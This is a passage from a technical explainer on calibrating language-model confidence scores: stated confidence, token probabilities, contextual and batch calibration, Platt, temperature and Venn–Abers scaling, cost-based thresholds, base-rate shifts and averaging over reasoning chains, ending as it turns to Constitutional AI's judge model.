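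A 0–20 scale worked slightly better than a 0–100 scale. Dai and Wang measured how much of the available information about correctness the stated confidence captured, with 1 meaning all of it. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 with the 0–20 scale, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 0.82 to 0.89. A 0–5 scale was too coarse. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't spread the answers out, since the models still chose numbers near 100.

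### Too few values for a threshold

The bunching of stated confidences at a few values is a practical problem for anyone who wants to accept confident answers and send the rest to a person. In the Amazon study *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. The model stated only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of 95%.

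Because the model states only a few distinct confidence values, the user can choose among only a few thresholds. One threshold rejected 23.6% of the answers, and the remaining answers were 97.9% accurate. The next higher threshold rejected 39.7% and raised the accuracy to 98.7%. A user who needed 98% accuracy had to use the higher threshold and review far more answers.

The study's main measure is AUARC, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. The curve plots accuracy on the remaining answers as a user rejects more of the least confident ones. The area under it is the average accuracy over all rejection rates, so higher is better.

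Tied scores can inflate this average. Suppose a model states 95% confidence for every answer and gets 80% right. No threshold can improve its accuracy, but by convention the curve ends at 100% when the user rejects everything. A straight line from 80% to 100% gives an AUARC of 0.90. Keeping the curve flat until the end gives 0.80, which is the accuracy a user could achieve.

Merdjanovska and colleagues show that this choice can reverse a comparison. Agreement among four samples was the best of five methods with straight lines (AUARC 0.808) but the worst with steps (0.683). Readers should therefore check how a paper handles ties before trusting its AUARC figures.

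### Information that doesn't reach the stated number

Even when a model's stated confidence is poor, the network may contain better information about its accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for this information in the activations of three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Activations are the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer. They fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's accuracy.

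They fitted another probe to predict the confidence that the model would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular, and for these two probes it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the two probes' directions were about as similar as two random ones.

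Stated confidence aligned less well with accuracy when the model gave it in the same reply as the answer. The researchers compared the direction separating high from low stated confidence with the one separating high from low accuracy. Their cosine similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem. Asking for the confidence in a separate call may therefore work better, although Tian and colleagues found no consistent benefit from doing so with ChatGPT.

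Probe directions are indirect evidence, because the probes used activations from different prompts, and because probes with perpendicular weights can still make correlated predictions. The Gemma 3 4B experiment supports the same conclusion more directly, since a probe separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.554 for stated confidence.

Miao and Ungar used their probes to correct the model's stated confidence. Their method estimates the model's accuracy from its activations, then changes the activations during a separate run so that the stated confidence matches the estimate. They report four to seven times better calibration, but the method requires full access to the network.

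### Reasoning models start from a few high values

Models that reason at length before answering have the same problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies per math question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B for *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5, and the stated confidence was high for wrong answers too.

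Reinforcement learning can reward better confidence directly. One common reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few frequently used values without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

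The reason is that reinforcement learning works on replies that the model samples. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 99% of its samples and 0.30 in the other 1%. The average penalty is 0.63 for stating 0.95 and only 0.21 for stating 0.30. But the training signal for 0.30 is its probability multiplied by its advantage over the average reward:

0.01 × 0.42 = 0.004

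If the model stated each value half the time, the signal would be 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.11, about 25 times as strong. A model that almost never states a low confidence is therefore very slow to learn to do so.

The trained model still lowered its confidence too little on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard math benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

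### Why comparisons with token probabilities disagree

The text before the answer can affect whether stated confidence beats token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this on 20 combinations of five open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and four question sets, with 734 to 1,155 questions per combination.

Each model first gave a short answer and a probability that the answer was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the grade fixed, and measured the token probability of that answer after different prompts. For an answer of several tokens, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

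| Prompt before the answer | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The question, with "Answer:" starting the model's reply | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| A request for only a short guess, with "Answer:" starting the reply | 0.721 | 0.702 |
| The original request for a guess and a probability, with "Guess:" starting the reply | 0.757 | 0.702 |

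Stated confidence looks much better than token probability with the bare question but worse with the original prompt, although the answers are identical. The AUROC of the token probability was higher with the original prompt in all 20 combinations. The better method changed in eight of them, counting only those with a statistically clear winner under both prompts. It also changed in eight combinations when Kim and Kang compared ECE instead.

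Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. This is probably because a chat model often answers a bare question with a full sentence, so the probability of a short answer depends partly on how likely the model is to reply briefly, which has little to do with whether the answer is right. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt.

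This also affects calibration. The average token probability was lower than accuracy in 18 combinations with the bare question, and higher in all 20 with the original prompt. Low scores look well calibrated when a model is usually wrong, and high scores when it is usually right, so which prompt appears better can depend on how difficult the questions are.

These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Tian and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples. In a 2024 study that Kim and Kang discuss, Ni and colleagues read token probabilities under a prompt that also asked for confidence, and found that the token probabilities were better on less common questions. The studies also used different models, questions and measures. Kim and Kang didn't rerun them, but they showed that changing the prompt alone can reverse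 the result.

The effect may be smaller for yes/no questions. When Kim and Kang turned two of the question sets into multiple choice and asked for a letter only, changing the prompt moved the AUROC gap between the methods by just 0.043 on average and never changed which method was better. A prompt that asks for only "yes" or "no" similarly leaves less room for differences in format.

Stated confidence can also depend on how an answer is spelled. When the researchers supplied an answer for the model to rate, replacing one accepted spelling with the dataset's standard one raised the stated probability by 0.114 on average. The correct answer got only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer. Anyone using the score to check answers from another source should therefore test it on answers from that source.

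### Averaging the digits

One repair uses the probabilities behind the stated number. Merdjanovska and colleagues call it "verbalization logprobs". For a two-digit confidence, it averages each digit over its possible values:

confidence = 10 × Σ_d d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ_d d × P(units digit = d)

Suppose a model writes "95". For the tens digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.7, 8 a probability of 0.2 and 7 a probability of 0.1, for an average of 8.6. For the units digit, it gave 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2, for an average of 4. The new confidence is 10 × 8.6 + 4 = 90. The result is approximate because the model computed the units probabilities after writing 9 as the tens digit, but the tens digit has the larger effect on the result.

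In 2022, Lin and colleagues used a similar average over GPT-3's five most probable tokens. The Amazon study tested the digit version with Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks. Cost is measured relative to asking for the label alone.

| Method | AUARC | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label's token | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
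| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.731 | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Stated confidence, average of four samples | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Stated confidence, digits averaged | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |

Averaging the digits raised the AUARC by 2.3 points with no extra compute. On the movie reviews, it increased the number of distinct values from eight to 630. But it raised the AUROC by only 0.9 points and barely changed the ECE. Much of the AUARC gain probably comes from breaking ties, because the stepwise AUARC penalizes ties more heavily than AUROC does.

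On the movie reviews, averaging the digits would let a user reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. The study's counts imply that rejecting some of the tied answers at random would also reach 98% on average, with about 26% rejected. Finer scores give the user more thresholds, but they don't necessarily put the tied answers in a better order.

The method also needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with models that return only text. Asking for two guesses works with these models, and it gave the best AUROC and ECE in this test.

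### Training for better stated confidence

Fine-tuning can change the stated numbers more than a new prompt can. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the Brier score to text. If q_i is the probability that the model will state i percent, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

loss = Σ_i q_i × (y − i/100)²

If the model puts a probability of 0.9 on "95" and 0.1 on "20" and its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.9 × 0.9025 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.82. Moving probability from "95" to "20" reduces the loss. Li and colleagues prove that the average loss is lowest when the model always states the available number closest to its true chance of being right. Their training needs only graded answers, whereas Lin and colleagues had to estimate a target confidence for each type of question.

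They trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, and tested them on it and four other sets. The table gives the ECE before and after training.

| Model | HotpotQA | StrategyQA (yes/no) | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.147 → 0.139 | 0.277 → 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.220 → 0.182 | 0.378 → 0.287 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.281 → 0.182 | 0.439 → 0.188 |

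Calibration improved on average for every model, but the gains were much smaller on the yes/no questions than on the training task. Including yes/no questions in the training data would probably improve calibration on them more.

The training data also needs enough low-confidence examples. In the Gemma 3 4B experiment, Cacioli first trained only on questions that the model usually got right, so nearly every target was high, and the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Adding the questions it usually got wrong raised the AUROC to 0.774. Cacioli made that change after seeing the first result, so the improvement needs replication. The model also almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

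CalibSFT, a method Wang and colleagues propose for reasoning models, gives the model low-confidence examples before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 replies to each question and gives each reply a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the reply's grade. If 30 of the 50 replies are right, the success rate is 0.6, so right replies get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3. The training set has equal numbers of replies for each target. The model learns to state the target for every reply, but it learns the reasoning only from right ones, so it doesn't learn to repeat mistakes.

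The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The reinforcement learning used the reward described earlier, and all the training questions were about math.

| Training | AUROC, math | ECE, math | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
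| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

The combination was best on all four measures, and CalibSFT also improved the results of four other reinforcement learning methods without lowering average accuracy. Used alone, CalibSFT made the ranking worse outside math, even though calibration improved. Even after both stages, the ECE on other subjects was twice as high as on math.

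## Correcting the score and choosing a threshold

Users can correct a model's scores without retraining it. If the model leans towards one answer, subtracting a constant from the log odds removes the lean, often without labelled cases. If the scores are too extreme or too close to 0.5, a curve fitted to labelled cases can turn them into better probabilities. If the user only has to decide whether to act, moving the threshold may be enough.

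### Measuring the lean on an empty input

One way to measure a lean is to ask the question with its content removed. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tried this with GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. Their prompt showed one negative and one positive film review with their labels, followed by a third review for GPT-3 to label. When they replaced the third review with "N/A", GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, compared with the 50% expected from a model with no lean.

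Their method, contextual calibration, makes the same kind of division as the correction by Holtzman and colleagues, with the empty input in place of the bare task wording. With two labels, it comes to:

corrected log odds = log odds − log odds for the empty input

In the example, the log odds for the empty input are ln(0.618 / 0.382) = 0.48. A review with a raw probability of 0.60 has log odds of 0.41, so its corrected log odds are −0.08 (from unrounded values) and the answer changes to "Negative". The correction has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.618. In their experiments, the researchers averaged over three empty inputs to make the estimate steadier.

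Much of the bias came from the examples in the prompt. GPT-3 favored labels that were common among the examples or came near the end, and words that were common in its training text. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. Reordering four examples could change the accuracy of a smaller GPT-3 model from 54.3% to 93.4%. The bias therefore needs to be measured again after any change to the prompt.

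Contextual calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The name is confusing because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, their goal is different from statistical calibration. The method makes "yes" and "no" equally likely for an empty input, but cases with a corrected score of 0.9 may still be true only 70% of the time.

### Measuring the lean on real cases

An empty input isn't always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of QNLI, a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If "N/A" replaces both, the two match, and the model leans towards saying that the sentence answers the question. Subtracting this artificial lean then pushes real cases too far in the other direction.

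Their alternative, batch calibration, measures the lean on the cases the user wants to classify. For a yes/no question, it works like this:

corrected log odds = log odds − average log odds over the batch

The table compares the accuracy of both methods for two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, with one example per label in the prompt.

| Task | Model | No correction | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
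|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | PaLM 2-S | 81.2% | 56.9% | 82.5% |
| QNLI | PaLM 2-L | 64.7% | 69.7% | 87.9% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | PaLM 2-S | 84.0% | 87.1% | 87.8% |
| BoolQ | PaLM 2-L | 90.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Average of 13 tasks | PaLM 2-S | 66.2% | 62.4% | 74.4% |
| Average of 13 tasks | PaLM 2-L | 75.2% | 77.8% | 81.1% |

Batch calibration had the best average for both models, and about ten unlabelled cases were enough for a good estimate. But on two tasks about whether sentences or questions mean the same thing, it lowered the larger model's accuracy by about three points.

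Zhou and colleagues also tried subtracting less or more than the full average, using labelled cases to choose the amount. This raised the smaller model's average accuracy only from 74.3% to 75.3%, so most of the benefit came from subtracting the full average, which needs no labels.

### Sixteen models on balanced yes/no questions

In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova compared a correction estimated without context to one estimated from real questions. They tested 16 open-weight models, taking two base models and their instruction-tuned versions from each of the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families.

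The questions came in two sets, each with as many yes answers as no answers. The 2,100 questions in COMPS-YNQ test general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, or whether a trolley does. Each of the 2,056 questions in EWoK-YNQ follows a sentence of context. If Chao is making Yan's job easier, for instance, is Chao helping Yan? The researchers took the answer with the larger total probability as the model's answer and measured its lean as

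bias = (number of yes answers − number of no answers) / number of questions

On balanced questions, this equals the measure that Hasan and colleagues used, from −1 for always "no" to +1 for always "yes".

When the prompt contained only the question, all four model families leaned towards "yes" on COMPS-YNQ, but MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned towards "no" on EWoK-YNQ. Adding an instruction and two worked examples reduced the lean in every family except MPT.

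Instruction-tuned models leaned less than their base versions, by 0.04 to 0.17 on average. But in the Llama 3.1 experiment on moral dilemmas, only the chatbot version leaned strongly, so post-training can evidently either reduce a lean or create one.

The "generic" correction uses the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" at the very start of a text, before any question. It subtracts their logarithms from the scores for each question. The "specific" correction uses the average scores on 80% of the questions to correct the other 20%, and repeats this five times so that every question gets a corrected answer. It calculates

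c = (1 / 2n) × [Σ log p(YES | Q_i) − Σ log p(NO | Q_i)]

where n is the number of questions in the 80%. The constant c is half the average log odds. Suppose the average log probability is −1.0 for "yes" and −2.2 for "no". Then c is 0.6, and subtracting 0.6 from every yes score and adding 0.6 to every no score brings both averages to −1.6. (The paper describes the signs the other way round, but that would double the gap between the averages, which doesn't fit the results.)

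The table shows how each correction changed the average bias and accuracy, relative to their original values.

| Questions and prompt | Generic: bias | Generic: accuracy | Specific: bias | Specific: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPS-YNQ, question only | −151% | −13.1% | −102% | +1.4% |
| EWoK-YNQ, question only | −136% | −6.1% | −91% | +2.1% |
| COMPS-YNQ, with examples | −56% | +2.1% | −93% | +7.2% |
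| EWoK-YNQ, with examples | −208% | −0.9% | −106% | +5.3% |

A change of −100% removes the lean, and −208% reverses it and leaves it slightly larger than before. The generic correction undercorrected in some cases and overcorrected in others, probably because a model's preference at the start of a document is a poor predictor of its preference after a question. The specific correction brought the lean close to zero in all four settings. It improved accuracy only modestly, since a relative gain of 5% takes a model from 60% to 63%. Most of the wrong answers therefore had other causes.

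The specific correction is essentially batch calibration. It doesn't use the correct answer to any individual question, but it assumes that yes and no are equally common. The invented model from earlier has log odds of −0.5 for every true case and −2.5 for every false one. In a balanced batch the average is −1.5, and subtracting it gives +1 and −1. If only 10% of the batch is true, the average is −2.3, and the corrected values are +1.8 and −0.2. Real scores vary from case to case, so with false cases this close to zero, many would become a "yes".

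### Fitting scores to labelled cases

With labelled cases, a user can correct the size of the scores as well as their lean. The two simplest methods work on the log odds z:

temperature scaling: q = σ(z / T)

Platt scaling: q = σ(a × z + b)

Here σ turns log odds into a probability, and q is the corrected probability. Fitting means choosing T, or a and b, to minimize the average penalty on the labelled cases. The penalty is usually the cross-entropy loss, as in pretraining.

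A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes scores away from it. A score of 0.5 doesn't change, so temperature scaling can't remove a lean towards yes or no. Platt scaling can, because b shifts every score. The table shows temperature scaling with T = 2 and Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −1.

| Raw P(yes) | Log odds | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
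| 0.98 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0.88 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.12 | −2 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually did as well as more flexible methods, or better. For one image classifier with 100 classes, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while a method with about 10,000 parameters raised it to 25.5%. The classifiers they tested were from 2017 and mostly had many classes. For yes/no answers, where a lean toward one answer is common, Platt scaling is the safer default because it needs only one more parameter than temperature scaling.

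Isotonic regression fits a step function to the labelled cases without assuming a particular curve. The function never goes down as the raw score rises, and it minimizes the squared error on those cases. Suppose five cases, from the lowest score to the highest, are false, true, false, true and true. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Five cases are too few to justify a probability of 1. The usual advice is to avoid isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 labelled cases.

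Venn–Abers prediction, which *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) introduced, shows how much the answer depends on the available labels. For each new case, it runs isotonic regression twice, once with the case added as false and once with it added as true. The two fits give the new case probabilities p0 and p1. A user who needs a single number can combine them:

p = p1 / (1 − p0 + p1)

If p0 is 0.60 and p1 is 0.80, p is 0.67. With a gap that wide, one extra label would change the estimate a lot, so it is uncertain. In the System of a Down example, p0 was 0.493 and p1 was 0.507, so the estimate of 0.50 was well supported for scores like that one and did not result from having too few labels.

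The method guarantees that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, although the user can't tell which. According to *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022), the guarantee requires only that the labelled and new cases be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter.

Giovannotti and Gammerman tested Venn–Abers prediction on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, using about 2,500 labelled BoolQ questions for fitting and 10,156 for testing. The resulting scores had low ECE at every temperature except very low ones, for both pairs of yes and no tokens they tried. Temperature scaling worked only near particular values, about 1.8 in one setup and 33 in another. A temperature of 33 turns 0.99 into 0.53, so in that setup it may have helped mainly by moving most scores close to 0.5. They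 did not include Platt scaling in the comparison, which might have matched much of Venn–Abers prediction's improvement with just two parameters.

These methods cannot fix a poor ranking, because they keep the cases in the same order, apart from ties that isotonic regression can create. *Beyond Ranking* (2026), a study of search-relevance scores, describes AUROC as what "calibration cannot change".

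### How many labels it takes

| Method | What the user estimates | Labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Log odds for an empty input | None |
| Batch calibration | Average log odds | None, but about 10 unlabelled cases |
| Temperature scaling | One number | About 50 |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | A few hundred |
| Isotonic regression | A step function | About 1,000 or more |
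| Venn–Abers prediction | Two step functions per new case | About 2,500 in the Llama 2 test |

These figures are rough guides. The figure for Venn–Abers prediction is what one experiment used, and Giovannotti and Gammerman leave the minimum open. Molas (2026) suggests the figure for Platt scaling in *Jev can't be calibrated*.

In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) tested temperature scaling on Jev, a decision model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. Jev sorted the messages into 77 categories and was right 79.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 88.1%. A temperature fitted on 50 labels cut the median ECE on the other messages from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400 labels, the ECE was 0.058, so the extra labels barely helped. A single temperature may have been too simple to remove the rest of the error.

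No temperature could correct the score for the 6.2% of messages where Jev gave the right category a probability of exactly 0. Its log odds are then minus infinity, and dividing by T doesn't change that.

In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) found nearly the opposite error in the same model. They used Jev to extract facts from Texas police crash reports, such as whether a driver had fallen asleep, and compared its answers with 2,416 human judgments. The scores ranked the cases well but overstated how common the events were. They were also not extreme enough, with a best-fitting slope of 1.63. Platt scaling and isotonic regression each reduced the calibration error on held-out cases from 0.0231 to 0.0069.

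So Jev's log odds needed shrinking for the banking messages and stretching for the crash reports. A correction fitted on one task could easily make the scores worse on another.

A user can draw a calibration curve to see which correction a task needs. This involves grouping cases with similar scores and plotting the share of each group whose correct answer is "yes" against the group's average score (scikit-learn, *Probability calibration*). If the curve lies entirely below the diagonal, the scores are too high and need to be shifted down. If it lies below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left, the scores are too extreme, and a temperature above 1 will help.

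### Turning costs into a threshold

Suppose a user has a calibrated probability p that a case is true and must decide whether to act on it, for example by blocking a payment that may be fraudulent. Let a false alarm cost C_fp and a miss cost C_fn, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Acting is cheaper when

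(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 is right only when the two errors are equally bad. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the standard reference for this calculation.

An example from scikit-learn treats lending to a bad borrower as five times as costly as turning away a good one. By the rule, the lender should refuse anyone whose probability of being a bad borrower is above 1/6, or about 0.17.

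Costs can also differ from case to case. Suppose that wrongly blocking a payment costs $5 and that missing a fraud costs the full amount of the payment. The threshold is then 5 / (5 + 20) = 0.20 for a $20 payment and 5 / (5 + 495) = 0.01 for a $495 payment.

The rule applies to calibrated probabilities, so using it directly on raw scores can set the threshold in the wrong place. After Platt scaling, the user can either apply the rule to the corrected scores or convert the threshold t back to raw log odds:

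z > (ln(t / (1 − t)) − b) / a

If a is 0.5 and b is −1, a threshold of 0.1 on the corrected scores corresponds to raw log odds of −2.39, or a raw P(yes) of 0.08.

Another option is to skip the probabilities, try many thresholds on labelled cases, and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This works even for badly calibrated scores, as long as they rank the cases well. The user should measure the result on other cases, because a threshold chosen on a small set partly fits that set's random variation. If the costs change, the user has to repeat the search, whereas with calibrated probabilities they only have to recalculate the threshold from the formula.

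### The default of 0.50 in decision models

The threshold is easy to overlook with decision models, because their services turn each score into a decision at 0.50 by default. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) tested this default in October 2026 on 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment rentals, which people had labelled as passing or failing. Failures included botched bookings and requests that the agent should have handed to a person. Six decision models gave each log a probability of failure: Jev, Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1 and d1-ultra, Cloudflare's Clef Flash and OpenAI's Decisions.

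The test balances two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged logs that really contain a failure, and recall is the share of failures that the model flags. The researchers chose thresholds to maximize F1, which combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They also wanted at least 80% on both measures, as a reasonable minimum for an automatic alert. Only Decider, d1-ultra and Decisions had a threshold that met this target. Moving the threshold away from 0.50 helped d1 and Clef Flash more than it helped these three, so the threshold caused much of those two models' poor performance at 0.50. Both models still fell short because their scores separated good and bad logs less well.

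With 100 logs, the exact figures are uncertain. Even if half of the logs were failures, a recall of 80% would have a standard error of about six points, so a model with recall just above the minimum could easily fall below it on new logs. Husain and Saha recommend five-fold cross-validation, which chooses the threshold on four-fifths of the cases, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every case has been tested.

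F1 also ignores how much harm each kind of error does. It suits a general comparison of models, but a user who knows these harms should minimize the total harm instead. When the harms are unknown or differ between users, results at any single threshold can favor the wrong model. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues for measures such as the Brier score, which reflect performance over many thresholds.

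Precision depends on the base rate too. Suppose a model flags 80% of failures and 10% of good logs. If half the logs are failures, 89% of its flags are correct. If only 10% are failures, 47% of its flags are correct, even with the same model and threshold.

### One score for users with different base rates

Molas argues that no fixed model can be calibrated for every user, because calibration depends on base rates. Two companies may define spam the same way, but spam may be far more common in one company's email than in the other's. If both give Jev the same email and prompt, they still get the same probability. TypeSafe advertises Jev's probabilities as calibrated, and Molas replies that they can be calibrated on TypeSafe's data but wrong on a customer's.

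Suppose a model gives a score of 0.80 to 8% of spam emails and 2% of legitimate ones. At a company where half of the emails are spam, 1,000 emails include 500 spam and 500 legitimate ones, so 40 spam emails and 10 legitimate ones get this score. Of these 50 emails, 80% are spam, so the score is correctly calibrated there.

At another company, only 10% of emails are spam, but spam and legitimate emails otherwise look the same as before. Out of 1,000 emails, 8 of the 100 spam emails (8%) and 18 of the 900 legitimate ones (2%) get the score. Only 8 of the 26 emails with that score are spam, or 31%. A filter that blocks everything above 0.5 would block all 26, most of them legitimate.

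The general formula is

new log odds = old log odds + ln(π_new / (1 − π_new)) − ln(π_old / (1 − π_old))

where π is the base rate. In the example, the log odds fall from 1.39 to −0.81. The change in base rate shifts every case by the same amount, just as a lean does.

The shift matters most for uncertain cases. A score of 0.999 at the first company would still correspond to 0.991 at the second. If a model can classify almost every case correctly from the text alone, its probabilities can be close to right for both companies.

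Molas also assumes that the model gets the same input from every user. A company could state its base rate in the prompt, and a good model would then give different probabilities to different companies. Current models probably don't do this reliably. Molas cites a report that Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads, and Islam cites a similar failure with a fair die. These are unusual questions for a classifier, but the failures suggest that users should test whether stating the base rate changes the scores by the right amount.

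The more dependable solution is to recalibrate on local cases, which Molas also recommends. A few hundred labelled emails would let Platt scaling correct the base rate along with other errors. If the company knows only its base rate, it can use the "prior shift" from *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026), a study of weekly stock-market forecasts:

corrected log odds = log odds − average log odds + ln(π / (1 − π))

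This method adds a term to batch calibration, replacing its assumption that yes and no are equally common. In the study, π came mostly from 35 years of market history, so the researchers could apply the shift after four of Jev's forecasts. They waited for 26 forecasts with known outcomes before using Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

A shift can't correct scores that are too close together or too far apart. In the earlier batch with 10% true cases, subtracting the average gave +1.8 for true cases and −0.2 for false ones. Adding ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.2 turns these into −0.4 and −2.4, or probabilities of 0.40 and 0.08. Their average over the batch is 0.12, close to the base rate. With a threshold of 0.1, the user would flag every true case and no false ones. But if both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the user would flag nothing, even though the scores separate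 the cases perfectly. With labelled cases, the user could see that the two groups of scores should be much further apart.

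## Answering in one pass or reasoning first

A model can answer a yes/no question in one pass, before writing anything else, or it can write out its reasoning first. Reasoning first often makes the answer more accurate, but it also changes what P(yes) measures, because the probability then depends on the model's own reasoning as well as on the prompt.

### What a chain of thought does to the score

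A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a question before answering. Suppose a model is asked whether a patch fixes a bug, and its P(yes) is 0.70 when it answers in one pass. If it reasons first, it may find that the function still fails on an empty list and conclude that the patch doesn't work. "No" is then almost the only word that fits, so P(yes) might be 0.01. On another run, the model may miss that failure and conclude that the patch works, and P(yes) might be 0.99.

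Each of these scores depends on one particular chain. The quantity the user wants is the average over all the chains the model could have written, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(yes | question) = Σ_r P(r | question) × P(yes | question, r)

Here r stands for a chain. If 70% of the chains lead to a score of 0.99 and 30% to a score of 0.01, the average is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.70. A user who runs the model once sees either 0.99 or 0.01 and can't tell from that score that other runs would often give the opposite answer.

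A P(yes) near 0 or 1 after reasoning therefore shows mainly that the answer follows from the argument, and is only weak evidence of whether the argument is right.

The average over chains can differ from the one-pass P(yes), since reasoning may change which answer the model favors. It also isn't automatically calibrated. If nearly every chain makes the same mistake, the average will strongly favor the wrong answer.

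### Averaging over several chains

No one can add up every possible chain, but a user can sample k of them at a temperature above zero and average the scores. When each score is close to 0 or 1, this is nearly the same as counting the yeses, and the standard error is about

√(p(1 − p) / k)

where p is the true average. The table shows the error for p = 0.7, and the number of tokens the model has to write if each chain is 500 tokens long.

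| Chains | Standard error | Tokens written | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 500 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2,500 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 5,000 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 50,000 | 0.21 |

Halving the error takes four times as many chains. With ten chains, an estimate of 0.7 is hard to distinguish from 0.5 or 0.9, so ten are enough to spot a doubtful case but not to determine reliably whether it falls above or below a threshold.

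The last column assumes that the average is calibrated, so that 70% of the questions like this one are true. It follows from a property of squared errors. For scores p_1 to p_k with average m, and an outcome y of 1 or 0,

average of (p_i − y)² = (m − y)² + variance of the scores

Averaging the chains instead of using one removes the variance term, so the Brier score of the averaged score is never worse than the average Brier score of the individual chains. In this example, most of the improvement comes from the first five or ten chains.

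Sampling more chains only when the first few disagree saves money, but it misses some doubtful cases. If a question's average is 0.7, five chains will all answer yes 17% of the time.

### The clamp in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic ran into this problem in 2022 when, for *Constitutional AI*, they trained an assistant to be harmless using a model's judgments instead of human ones. The judge model received a conversation, two possible replies and a written principle, and chose which reply, (A) or (B), fitted the principle better. Its probabilities for the two letters became the training targets for a second model, which learned to score replies.

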